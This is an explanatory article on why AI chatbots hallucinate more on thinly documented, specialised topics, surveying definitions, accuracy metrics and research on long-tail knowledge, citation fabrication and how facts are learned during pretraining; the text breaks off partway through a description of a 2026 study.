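# Why AI chatbots are less accurate on specialised topics than on general ones

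## What is a hallucination, and how is a chatbot's accuracy measured?

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out written requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous collection of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots answer questions far more reliably on well-documented subjects than on subjects people have written little about, but their answers sound equally fluent and confident on both. Researchers call the false statements hallucinations, but they define the term and calculate the rate in different ways, so two careful studies of the same model can report very different rates.

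### How a model learns, and how it becomes a chatbot

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next word of a document from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Its output is a probability for every word that could follow. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly, so that the word that really came next receives a higher probability, and repeats this across the whole collection. The probability of a complete sentence is the product of these steps:

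P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The text used in this procedure has no labels marking sentences as true or false, as OpenAI explained in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. It picks up facts as a by-product. If its parameters give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is", they hold that fact in a usable form. Encoding means storing a fact in the parameters, and recall means producing it when a user asks. A model may have encoded a fact and still fail to recall it in reply to a particular question.

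Post-training is the stage that turns the pre-trained model into a chatbot. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers and tasks they can grade. They often hope to reduce hallucinations at this stage, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Post-training also affects how readily a chatbot abstains, meaning it declines to answer or says "I don't know".

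A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from its parameters alone, without a web search or a supplied document. Many chatbots can now search the web, and their answers then depend partly on the pages they find. Stored knowledge still matters when they search, because a model has to recognise an acronym or a technical term before it can write a sensible query, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience*. Their test, which the firm Artificial Analysis runs, consists of 6,000 factual questions that models must answer without tools.

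### The forms a hallucination takes

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false, or that its stated source does not support. The word "plausible" excludes spelling mistakes and gibberish, which readers notice at once.

The most noticeable form of hallucination is fabrication, in which the model invents something that does not exist, such as a paper, a court case or a software package. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title. DeepSeek's answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", supposedly from Harvard in 2005. Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001.

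A model can also cite a real source but attach a false detail to it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that correctly cited SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, but said that it covered time-sensitive knowledge. OpenAI wanted questions whose answers do not change over time. A reader who checked only the reference would have missed the error.

Sometimes a statement mentions only real things but connects them wrongly. For example, philosophers who study knowledge discuss a thought experiment in which a traveller looks at a real barn in a countryside full of fake barn façades. The answer key that Jackson and colleagues use credits the idea to Carl Ginet. A chatbot that named Alvin Goldman, another philosopher in the same field, would be attributing a real idea to the wrong person.

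Outdated facts are different again, because they used to be correct. Twenty-two public broadcasters tested chatbots' answers to news questions in late May and early June 2025. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), reported that when journalists asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis, who had died in April.

### False, or merely unsupported?

Not every researcher would count that last answer as a hallucination. The word entered language research through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers studying automatic summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to mean factual errors in general. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and uses Sherlock Holmes to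 show how the definitions can conflict. Suppose a user supplies a passage in which Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the chatbot replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a specialist in factual questions might call it correct.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucination from factual error. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with text the user supplied. By this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although the 2024 Paris Games have since made the answer false. If a user asks about a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the model answers that they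 took place in Paris, the answer is true but still a hallucination. The paper separates the two problems because they have different remedies. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, which requires no added knowledge, whereas an out-of-date model needs new information.

This definition is hard to apply because outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contain. Fan and colleagues accept the principle but found "inconsistent with training data" hard to test, so they ask the model to cite sources and check its statements against them. The broader definition is safer for someone deciding whether to believe an answer, because an answer that names a former pope as the current one is as misleading as one that names an invented pope. However, a single rate based on it can mix false statements with statements that merely lack support. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*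 (2025) notes that unsupported statements are often accurate.

Liu and colleagues propose that researchers state in every study what they treat as the truth, what information the model had, and which source to follow when sources conflict. Each of the model's claims is then judged true, false or unknown, and only the false ones count as hallucinations.

These choices change the published figures a great deal. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) summarises the broadcasters' test of more than 3,000 answers from four chatbots. Journalists found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45%. When one OpenAI model answered Fan and colleagues' research questions with web search, the reference itself failed for 6.4% of its claims, while the cited work did not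 support the content of 51.6%.

### What "specialised" can mean

The word "specialised" is just as imprecise. It can refer to a rare fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while a private person's may appear in only one obituary. The many facts that each appear only rarely in the training data make up the long tail.

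"Specialised" can also refer to a technical field such as medicine, law or engineering. A technical field is not necessarily obscure. Many web pages describe the symptoms of diabetes, for example. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions from five subject areas. The hallucination rate did not seem to depend on the subject area, but the models had a great deal of trouble with little-known artworks and papers.

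A third sense is fine detail within a familiar subject. NumPy is a widely used package for numerical work in the programming language Python, and any chatbot can describe it. One question from Jackson and colleagues asks in which version a particular function first accepted an empty list as one of its settings. The answer is 1.5.0, and they instruct graders to reject "1.5" as incomplete. Fan and colleagues suggest that such details are harder because the titles of papers and the names of functions recur all over the web, while the particulars typically appear only in the full text.

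Finally, a topic may be local or recent. Another question in the same test is about which county contained the 79-acre farm in dispute in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The answer is Faulkner County, but the grading instructions include a sample reply that names Polk County instead. Recent events are difficult for a different reason, because the training data stop at some date and may include little or nothing about later events.

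The Arkansas farm is technical, local, rare and a fine detail all at once, which is why these senses of "specialised" are easy to confuse. The important property for a language model is how much text there is on a topic. A topic is thinly documented if few documents in the training data cover it. Many, but not all, specialised topics are thinly documented.

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and silences

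The simplest tests use questions with one short answer. In AA-Omniscience, a second language model compares each reply with the answer key and gives it one of four grades. For example, one question is how much heat a short ton of coal coke yields, in millions of British thermal units. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain, the reply counts as "not attempted", even if it also mentions possible answers.

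Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct, i the incorrect, a the abstentions, and N the total. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

- Accuracy = c / N
- Wrong-guess rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The wrong-guess rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the test, publishes the wrong-guess rate as the "hallucination rate", a name that causes much misunderstanding.

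Take two imaginary models that each face 100 questions, with no partially correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 38 | 5 |
| Abstained | 2 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Wrong-guess rate | 38/40 = 95% | 5/45 = 11% |
| Net score | 22 | 50 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 38/98 = 39% | 5/60 = 8% |

Model A's "95% hallucination rate" is its wrong-guess rate, meaning that when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one 95% of the time instead of abstaining. Readers will probably mistake this figure for the share of its answers that are false, which is 39%. A model with 98 right answers, 2 wrong ones and no abstentions would have a wrong-guess rate of 100%, though hardly anyone would call it unreliable. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model, an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its maximum setting.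 The difference implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a wrong-guess rate of a little over half.

Accuracy alone can be as misleading as the wrong-guess rate, because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older model is slightly more accurate, but its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) is −51, compared with −4 for the newer one.

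One weakness of the net score is that a model that refuses every question scores zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. The score also assumes that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half. Kalai and colleagues consider that threshold unsuitable for some uses, because a mistaken limit on an elevator's capacity does far more harm than a mistaken acronym. Errors in the answer key also affect every measure. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* puts the inherent error rate of its own questions at about 3%.

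To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some indication of how likely its answer is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it rains on about 70% of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration differs from accuracy, because a model that is rarely right can still be well calibrated if it expresses suitably low confidence.

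Most real answers run to several paragraphs, so a single grade of right or wrong doesn't describe them well. Researchers split a long answer into atomic claims, which are single statements that a person or a program can check separately. The claim error rate is the share of checked statements that are false or unsupported. Fan and colleagues use a language model to pick out the claims, sample up to five from each reply, and compare them with the full text of the sources. For computer code, they grade the whole reply because one line often depends on another. The unit of grading matters when comparing studies, because an answer with one false claim out of twenty has a claim error rate of 5% but may count as a failure in a study that grades whole answers.

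## How much does accuracy fall from well-known topics to obscure ones?

Language models are much less accurate about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, even when the questions are of the same kind. In one large test from 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered 40% of questions about the best-known people, works and places, and 19% of those about the least known. Newer models make fewer errors on both, but a gap remains. Its size depends on how researchers measure it, especially whether they count unverifiable statements as errors.

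### Counting the documents behind each answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with models whose training text was public, so that they could count how many documents supported each answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", their software counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This method is rough, since only a third of the 300 such documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, though another 27% contained something relevant.

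Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, the largest model they tested on public data, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. Accuracy depended on how much text covered the particular fact. When the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them did not predict accuracy. A model can therefore train on many documents about Dante and still miss a fact about him that few of them contain.

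Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. In one test, people answered the same kind of question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. They did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while the models did worst on those.

Second, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of trivia questions, about 30% of the collection. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but the two differed little on questions that had only a few, because both did poorly. Both models answered the same questions, so this is good evidence that the missing documents caused the drop in accuracy.

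The researchers also compared five text collections assembled by different groups. Facts that appeared in many documents in one collection tended to appear in many documents in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). Models from different developers are therefore likely to lack the same facts.

### Popularity as a substitute for document counts

Most developers do not publish their training data, so later researchers usually estimate how well a subject is documented from its popularity, often measured by visits to its Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured popularity this way in PopQA, a test of about 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

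Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% of those 4,000 questions correctly, not far behind the much larger GPT-3. Kandpal and colleagues found that size helped more, with accuracy on rare facts rising steadily as BLOOM models got larger. But they estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

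Unlike those two studies, *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separated wrong answers from abstentions, by telling 16 models to reply "unsure" when they were not confident. The researchers ranked subjects by popularity and divided them into three groups, each accounting for a third of the total popularity. The groups are very unequal in size, and the least popular one contains 99.9% of the films and other titles. The test has about 18,000 questions, spread almost equally over the groups.

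| | Well known | Intermediate | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: right | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4: wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4: unsure or no answer | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B): right | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B): wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 (70B): unsure or no answer | 53.5% | 53.8% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 abstained far more often on obscure subjects, so it gave fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, abstained at almost the same rate throughout, and its wrong answers increased. But when the models did answer, both were wrong more often on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. The share of answers that were wrong rose from 37% to 46% for GPT-4 and from 65% to 86% for Llama 2.

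These tests draw their subjects from databases, which may not resemble what people ask about. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) instead took 7,919 names from real conversations with chatbots, 52% of which had no Wikipedia page. They asked 15 models for a paragraph on each, split the paragraphs into individual claims and used software to check them against web pages. They then compared eight of the models on subjects with and without a Wikipedia page, counting a reply as correct only if every claim had support. All eight did significantly worse on the subjects without one, including two that could search the web.

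Accuracy looks much lower when one unsupported claim counts against a whole paragraph. On the 5,891 subjects that the five best models all answered, web pages supported 95% of GPT-4o's claims, but only 40% of its paragraphs had no unsupported claims. The researchers also reviewed the flagged claims of three models by hand and found that between 19% and 27% were not mistakes.

### What newer models do

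All the models in these four studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5, released in 2025, and two small older models. They asked for descriptions of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, ranging from well-known subjects such as the Yangtze to obscure ones such as the Pequonnock River, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the share of claims supported by the subject's own Wikipedia page for GPT-5 and one of the small models.

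| | Llama 3 (8B), well known | Llama 3 (8B), obscure | GPT-5, well known | GPT-5, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 58% | 25% | 74% | 50% |
| Disasters | 72% | 43% | 88% | 63% |
| Cars | 53% | 32% | 77% | 63% |

GPT-5 scored higher throughout, but its scores were still 14 to 25 percentage points lower on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. Part of that gap may come from checking claims against Wikipedia, whose pages on obscure subjects are short and may omit true facts about, say, a minor river. When Braslavski and colleagues added other Wikipedia pages as evidence, the gap shrank to between 8 and 14 points. However, most of the change came from lower scores on well-known subjects, and the researchers suspect that the extra pages sometimes made the checking software less accurate.

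River lengths allow a cleaner comparison because each answer can be measured against a recorded value. GPT-5's typical error (root mean square) was 51 km for well-known rivers and 99 km for obscure ones, even though the obscure rivers are generally shorter.

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) ask models to list everything they know about a subject, then compare the lists with Wikipedia and other web pages. They measure the share of the model's statements that those pages support and the share of the facts in those pages that the model mentions. The second measure is needed because a model that lists only a few facts, all of them correct, scores well on the first even though it leaves much out.

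Their instructions also tell the models that a little-known subject might yield only five or ten facts, and that they should return an empty list for a subject they do not recognise. In the test by Braslavski and colleagues, GPT-5 made about 30 checkable claims about a well-known river and 27 about an obscure one, although it was less accurate on the obscure rivers.

The error rate is hard to measure on subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. *LLMpedia* (2026) checked encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini had written from its stored knowledge. On subjects with a Wikipedia page, 68.4% of the statements were true, 1.2% were false and 30.4% were unverifiable. On subjects without one, where the checkers relied on other web pages, 57.6% were true, 0.6% were false and 41.8% were unverifiable. Accuracy therefore falls by about 11 percentage points if unverifiable statements count as errors, but doesn't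 fall if only statements shown to be false count.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found no significant decline in accuracy as subjects became more remote from the starting point. Researchers asked a model for facts about one subject, then about each thing named in its answer, and so on. Overall accuracy was only about 75%.

Obscurity also has little effect when a task depends more on reasoning than on recall. *CommonWhy* (2026) tested the same everyday reasoning about cause and effect with both famous and obscure subjects. OpenAI's o3 scored 68.5% on the famous subjects and 67.9% on the obscure ones. But answers with sound logic often contained invented facts, especially when the subject was obscure.

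### Three disorders within one field

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in June 2025 for six literature reviews, each with at least 20 citations. The reviews covered three mental disorders with very different amounts of existing research. Major depression is widely known and heavily studied, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) least of all.

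The researchers asked GPT-4o for a general overview of each disorder and a specialised review of its digital treatments, such as apps. More than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o produced 176 citations in all, and the researchers searched for each one in several databases.

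| | Fabricated citations | Real citations without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, general | 1 of 35 (3%) | 26 of 34 (76%) |
| Depression, specialised | 3 of 33 (9%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Binge eating, general | 6 of 36 (17%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Binge eating, specialised | 11 of 24 (46%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Body dysmorphic, general | 10 of 31 (32%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Body dysmorphic, specialised | 4 of 17 (24%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |

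Overall, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. The rates for the two less familiar disorders were significantly higher than the rate for depression, but not significantly different from each other. Many fabrications looked convincing. Of the 33 that included a DOI (an article's permanent identifier), 21 linked to a real but unrelated paper.

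Many real citations also contained errors, most often a wrong DOI. Of the real citations on body dysmorphic disorder, 10 of 34 (29%) were free of errors, compared with 64% for depression and 60% for binge eating disorder. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 20 of 34 (59%), which makes real citations on the three disorders look about equally accurate, but its table and results section both give 10. Of all citations, including fabricated ones, the share that were real and error-free was 60% for depression, 43% for binge eating disorder and 21% for body dysmorphic disorder.

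Narrowing the question had a much less consistent effect. Specialised reviews had a higher fabrication rate overall (24% against 17%), but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The difference was significant only for binge eating disorder. For body dysmorphic disorder, the general review did worse, with 14% of its real citations free of errors compared with 54% in the specialised one, which suggests that a narrow question is not enough on its own to cause errors.

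The study is small, and each row of the table comes from a single reply, so one unrepresentative reply could have skewed a whole row. GPT-4o is also no longer a current model.

### Does the choice of model matter more than the topic?

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested newer models on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries or strokes. In March 2026 they gave GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 ten topics each and asked for ten recent references per topic, with web search switched off. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one. They found errors in 55% and judged 28% to be entirely invented.

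DeepSeek-V3 made errors in 23% of its references, compared with 69% for GPT-5.3 and 73% for Grok-4. Half of Grok-4's references did not exist. Error rates are probably lower in normal use, because chatbots can often search the web and the prompt in this test required exactly ten references, whether or not the model could produce ten real ones.

The three models' combined error rate ranged from 37% to 73% across topics, a narrower range than between models. This does not show that topic matters less in general, because all ten topics belong to one specialty and Seifi and Seyfi did not measure how much literature exists on each. They also warn that their topic comparisons are weak because each model supplied only ten references per topic.

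The detailed results show how erratic such small samples can be. Grok-4 made no errors on the topic of dangerously high pressure inside the skull, while GPT-5.3 made errors in nine of its ten references. On two other topics, all of Grok-4's references were faulty.

An older comparison also found a large difference between models. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) examined short papers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on the same 42 broad topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

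Braslavski and colleagues varied both the model and the obscurity of the subject over a wide range, so their figures allow a fair comparison of the two effects. Replacing the small Llama 3 model with GPT-5 raised the share of supported claims by 16 to 31 percentage points, depending on the subject. Moving from obscure subjects to well-known ones, with the same model, raised it by 14 to 33 points. The two effects are about equally large, and a better model does not always make up for an obscure subject, since GPT-5 scored lower on obscure rivers than the small model did on famous ones.

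### Asking the same question again

Linardon and colleagues generated each review once, and Seifi and Seyfi kept the first list each model produced. If a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, some of the apparent differences between topics may be due to chance.

The largest recent measurement covers questions that call for a list, such as a request for five robot vacuum cleaners that suit a flat with pets. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 of these questions in July 2026, repeating each one 50 times per service in each of two countries. Two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. The individual question accounted for 69% of the variation in stability, while the broad topic (facts, health, science, local matters or products) accounted for 3%.

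The researchers did not check whether answers were correct, and many of these questions have several good answers, so the 32% is not an error rate. They also did not measure how obscure each subject was. Repeating a question to the same chatbot also misses some disagreements between chatbots. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity gave the same three sports every time, none of them Kambala.

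Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, do connect repetition with obscurity. They asked GPT-4.1-mini for facts about Hammurabi, then about everything it had named, and continued until they had a small database on ancient Babylon. They repeated the process ten times with identical settings, keeping randomness to a minimum.

They then scored how far the names in different runs overlapped, from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared). The score was 0.51 for the best-documented quarter of the names in Wikidata, a large public database of facts, and 0.22 for names missing from Wikidata. Some of that difference comes from wording, since "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" count as two names. When they also accepted near-matches, 72% of the best-documented names had a counterpart in another run, compared with 49% of those missing from Wikidata. The model's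 output was therefore less repeatable on obscure subjects, although the experiment compared lists of names rather than answers to a fixed question.

Obscurity explains less about errors that appear when a question is reworded. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested a small Llama 2 model, now long out of date. It correctly completed a sentence about the mathematician Isaac Barrow's field of expertise, but when asked for his professional field, it answered that this was unclear. Such failures were only weakly related to how popular the subject was.

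Sources seem to vary more across repeated runs of the same prompt than the content they support. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes ten runs of a commercial research agent on one prompt. The reports were more likely to mention the same organisations than to cite the same web pages. This is a reason for caution about any citation study that uses only one reply per topic.

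None of these studies asked a current chatbot the same short factual questions many times and sorted the results by how well documented the answers were, though the method exists. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), for example, uses eight attempts per question to distinguish facts that a model gets right every time from those it gets right only sometimes.

### Documentation or field?

Differences in accuracy between fields may reflect differences in popularity. In Head-to-Tail, GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of questions about well-known films and film-makers, but only 16% of those about well-known scholars, papers and journals. Sun and colleagues think the low popularity of academic subjects is the likely reason for the lower score. They defined "well known" separately within each field, and a well-known scholar is far less famous than a well-known film. Among obscure subjects, where films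 lose their advantage in fame, the gap between the two fields shrank from 43 percentage points to 7.

Differences within a field can be just as large. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59% on well-known films to 11% on obscure ones. Linardon and colleagues studied three mental health disorders, and the fabrication rate for two of them was more than four times the rate for depression. Together with the retraining experiment, which changed the documents but not the questions, these results indicate that how well a topic is documented predicts accuracy better than its field does.

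Popularity is still an imperfect predictor of accuracy, partly because models can guess some facts. In PopQA, models answered questions about which country something was in with high accuracy, and popularity made no visible difference. Mallen and colleagues suspect that the models often inferred the country from the name. Authors and film directors are much harder to guess from a name, and the larger models' accuracy on those questions depended strongly on popularity.

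## Why does a model know common facts better than rare ones?

A language model learns a fact gradually, becoming slightly more likely to reproduce it after each document that states it. Later training on other documents partly reverses this gain. A common fact appears again before the gain is lost, but a rare one may not. Even so, the strongest models in a large 2026 test had stored nearly all the rare Wikipedia facts tested, though they often failed to produce them when asked.

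### How a fact gets into the parameters

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this process step by step. They used OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its partly trained versions and its training data. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, so that the content could not have been in OLMo's earlier training data. They then added these passages to the training text and, after every training step, measured the probability OLMo assigned to the key phrase in each of 1,800 test sentences.

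The probability jumped soon after a passage appeared, then fell as training continued on ordinary text. When a passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, the gains added up despite the drops in between.

An example with invented numbers shows why the interval between exposures matters. Suppose the right name starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, each exposure triples it, and training on other text halves it before the next exposure. The probability then grows by half with each exposure and reaches about 33% after 20. If the exposures are further apart, so that training on other text cuts the probability to a third instead, it returns to its starting point every time, however long training lasts.

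In the real experiment, forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. If R(t) is the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak, the measurements roughly fit

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

where a larger a means faster forgetting. By this formula, a model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Reworded passages usually faded more slowly than exact copies, although this advantage had mostly gone in the version of OLMo that had trained longest.

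Because the gain from seeing a fact eventually fades to zero, Chang and colleagues hypothesise that a model never learns facts that come up less often than some "learnability threshold". They expect this threshold to vary between facts, for example with the number of related facts in the training data. They also found that a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, while a model late in its training gained no more than the same model earlier on. More training data may therefore help mainly because more facts recur often enough for the model to learn them.

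Models forget facts because facts share parameters, so an adjustment that helps with one fact can damage another. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of one group of invented people, then on biographies of a new group. Within a few hundred steps, performance on the first group collapsed, before the models had learned much about the second. Mixing some of the old biographies back in reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop.

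The same experiments show that a model learns what is typical before it learns facts about individual people. It first learned which cities, universities and employers were common. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time, when it could have named a plausible university for someone but not the right one. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the position where it produces the answer. When Zucchet and colleagues gave an untrained model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Making some people appear more often than others in the training data shortened the plateau, but the model was then slower to learn about the people who appeared least.

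### Why the wording matters

A model can memorise a sentence and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, such as where someone was born, and tested them on the other half.

When each person had just one biography, the models could recite it but answered hardly any of the questions correctly. Making the models larger or training them longer did not help. Accuracy improved greatly when each person had several biographies that differed in wording or sentence order.

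Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal activity to find out why. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton. After training on a single biography of her, a model linked her birthplace to the whole sequence of words before it, so a question containing only her name did not retrieve it. When the training data included varied biographies of her, the model linked the birthplace to her name.

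This puts rare facts at a further disadvantage, since a fact that appears in few documents also appears in few wordings. The disadvantage is smaller with real training data than in the experiment, however, because web text contains many well-covered people and many questions with answers, and both helped in the experiment. Adding varied biographies for some of the people also improved the answers about people with only one. When the training text included questions and answers about half of the people from the start, accuracy reached 86.6%, even with a single biography per person.

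### How much a model can hold

It might seem that rare facts go missing because a model runs out of room. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured the room in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, because 2¹⁶ is close to 67,200, and all the details in one of their invented biographies take 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters and calculated

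capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored / number of parameters

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the biographies of nearly 4 million people. When each fact appeared 100 times, the figure was about 1 bit per parameter. Any statement of a fact counts as an appearance, whatever its wording, so a famous fact may appear thousands of times in one pass through a large collection of web pages.

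At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites later work that found about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites a calculation that storing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. If these figures carry over to real text, a large model has room for most of what an encyclopaedia contains, and is limited more by how many times it is trained on each fact.

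Adding what Allen-Zhu and Li call junk to the training text lowers that limit further. In another experiment, junk made up seven-eighths of the text. It described 100 million other invented people and was neither false nor badly written, but most of these people appeared once or never, so the models learned almost nothing about them. The models saw each useful fact 100 times, as before, yet their capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. Showing the useful facts more often recovered much of the loss, but even with 1,000 exposures to each one, capacity was still 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk.

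The junk did harm because it was varied. When the junk described only 1,000 people over and over, the models' capacity for useful facts did not fall. Adding a label at the start of each useful passage cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The models learned from the training text alone that labelled passages were worth storing. A website's name might serve the same purpose in real training data.

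These models were small and their biographies far more uniform than real documents, so the exact factors are unlikely to hold for a commercial chatbot. But the web contains an enormous number of details that appear only once or twice, and the experiment suggests that training on them interferes with learning moderately rare facts that a model might otherwise have learned.

### Never stored, or out of reach?

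A model can get a rare fact wrong because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but cannot recall it. Adding a missing fact requires more training data or a larger model, while better post-training might be enough to fix a failure of recall.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, published in February 2026, Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google tried to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. Their test, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

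Two of the ten questions test encoding. They give the model the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name, then have it either finish the sentence or answer who the bassist was. This is meant to recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data.

Four questions test recall without providing the Wikipedia text. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two ask the reverse question of which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these.

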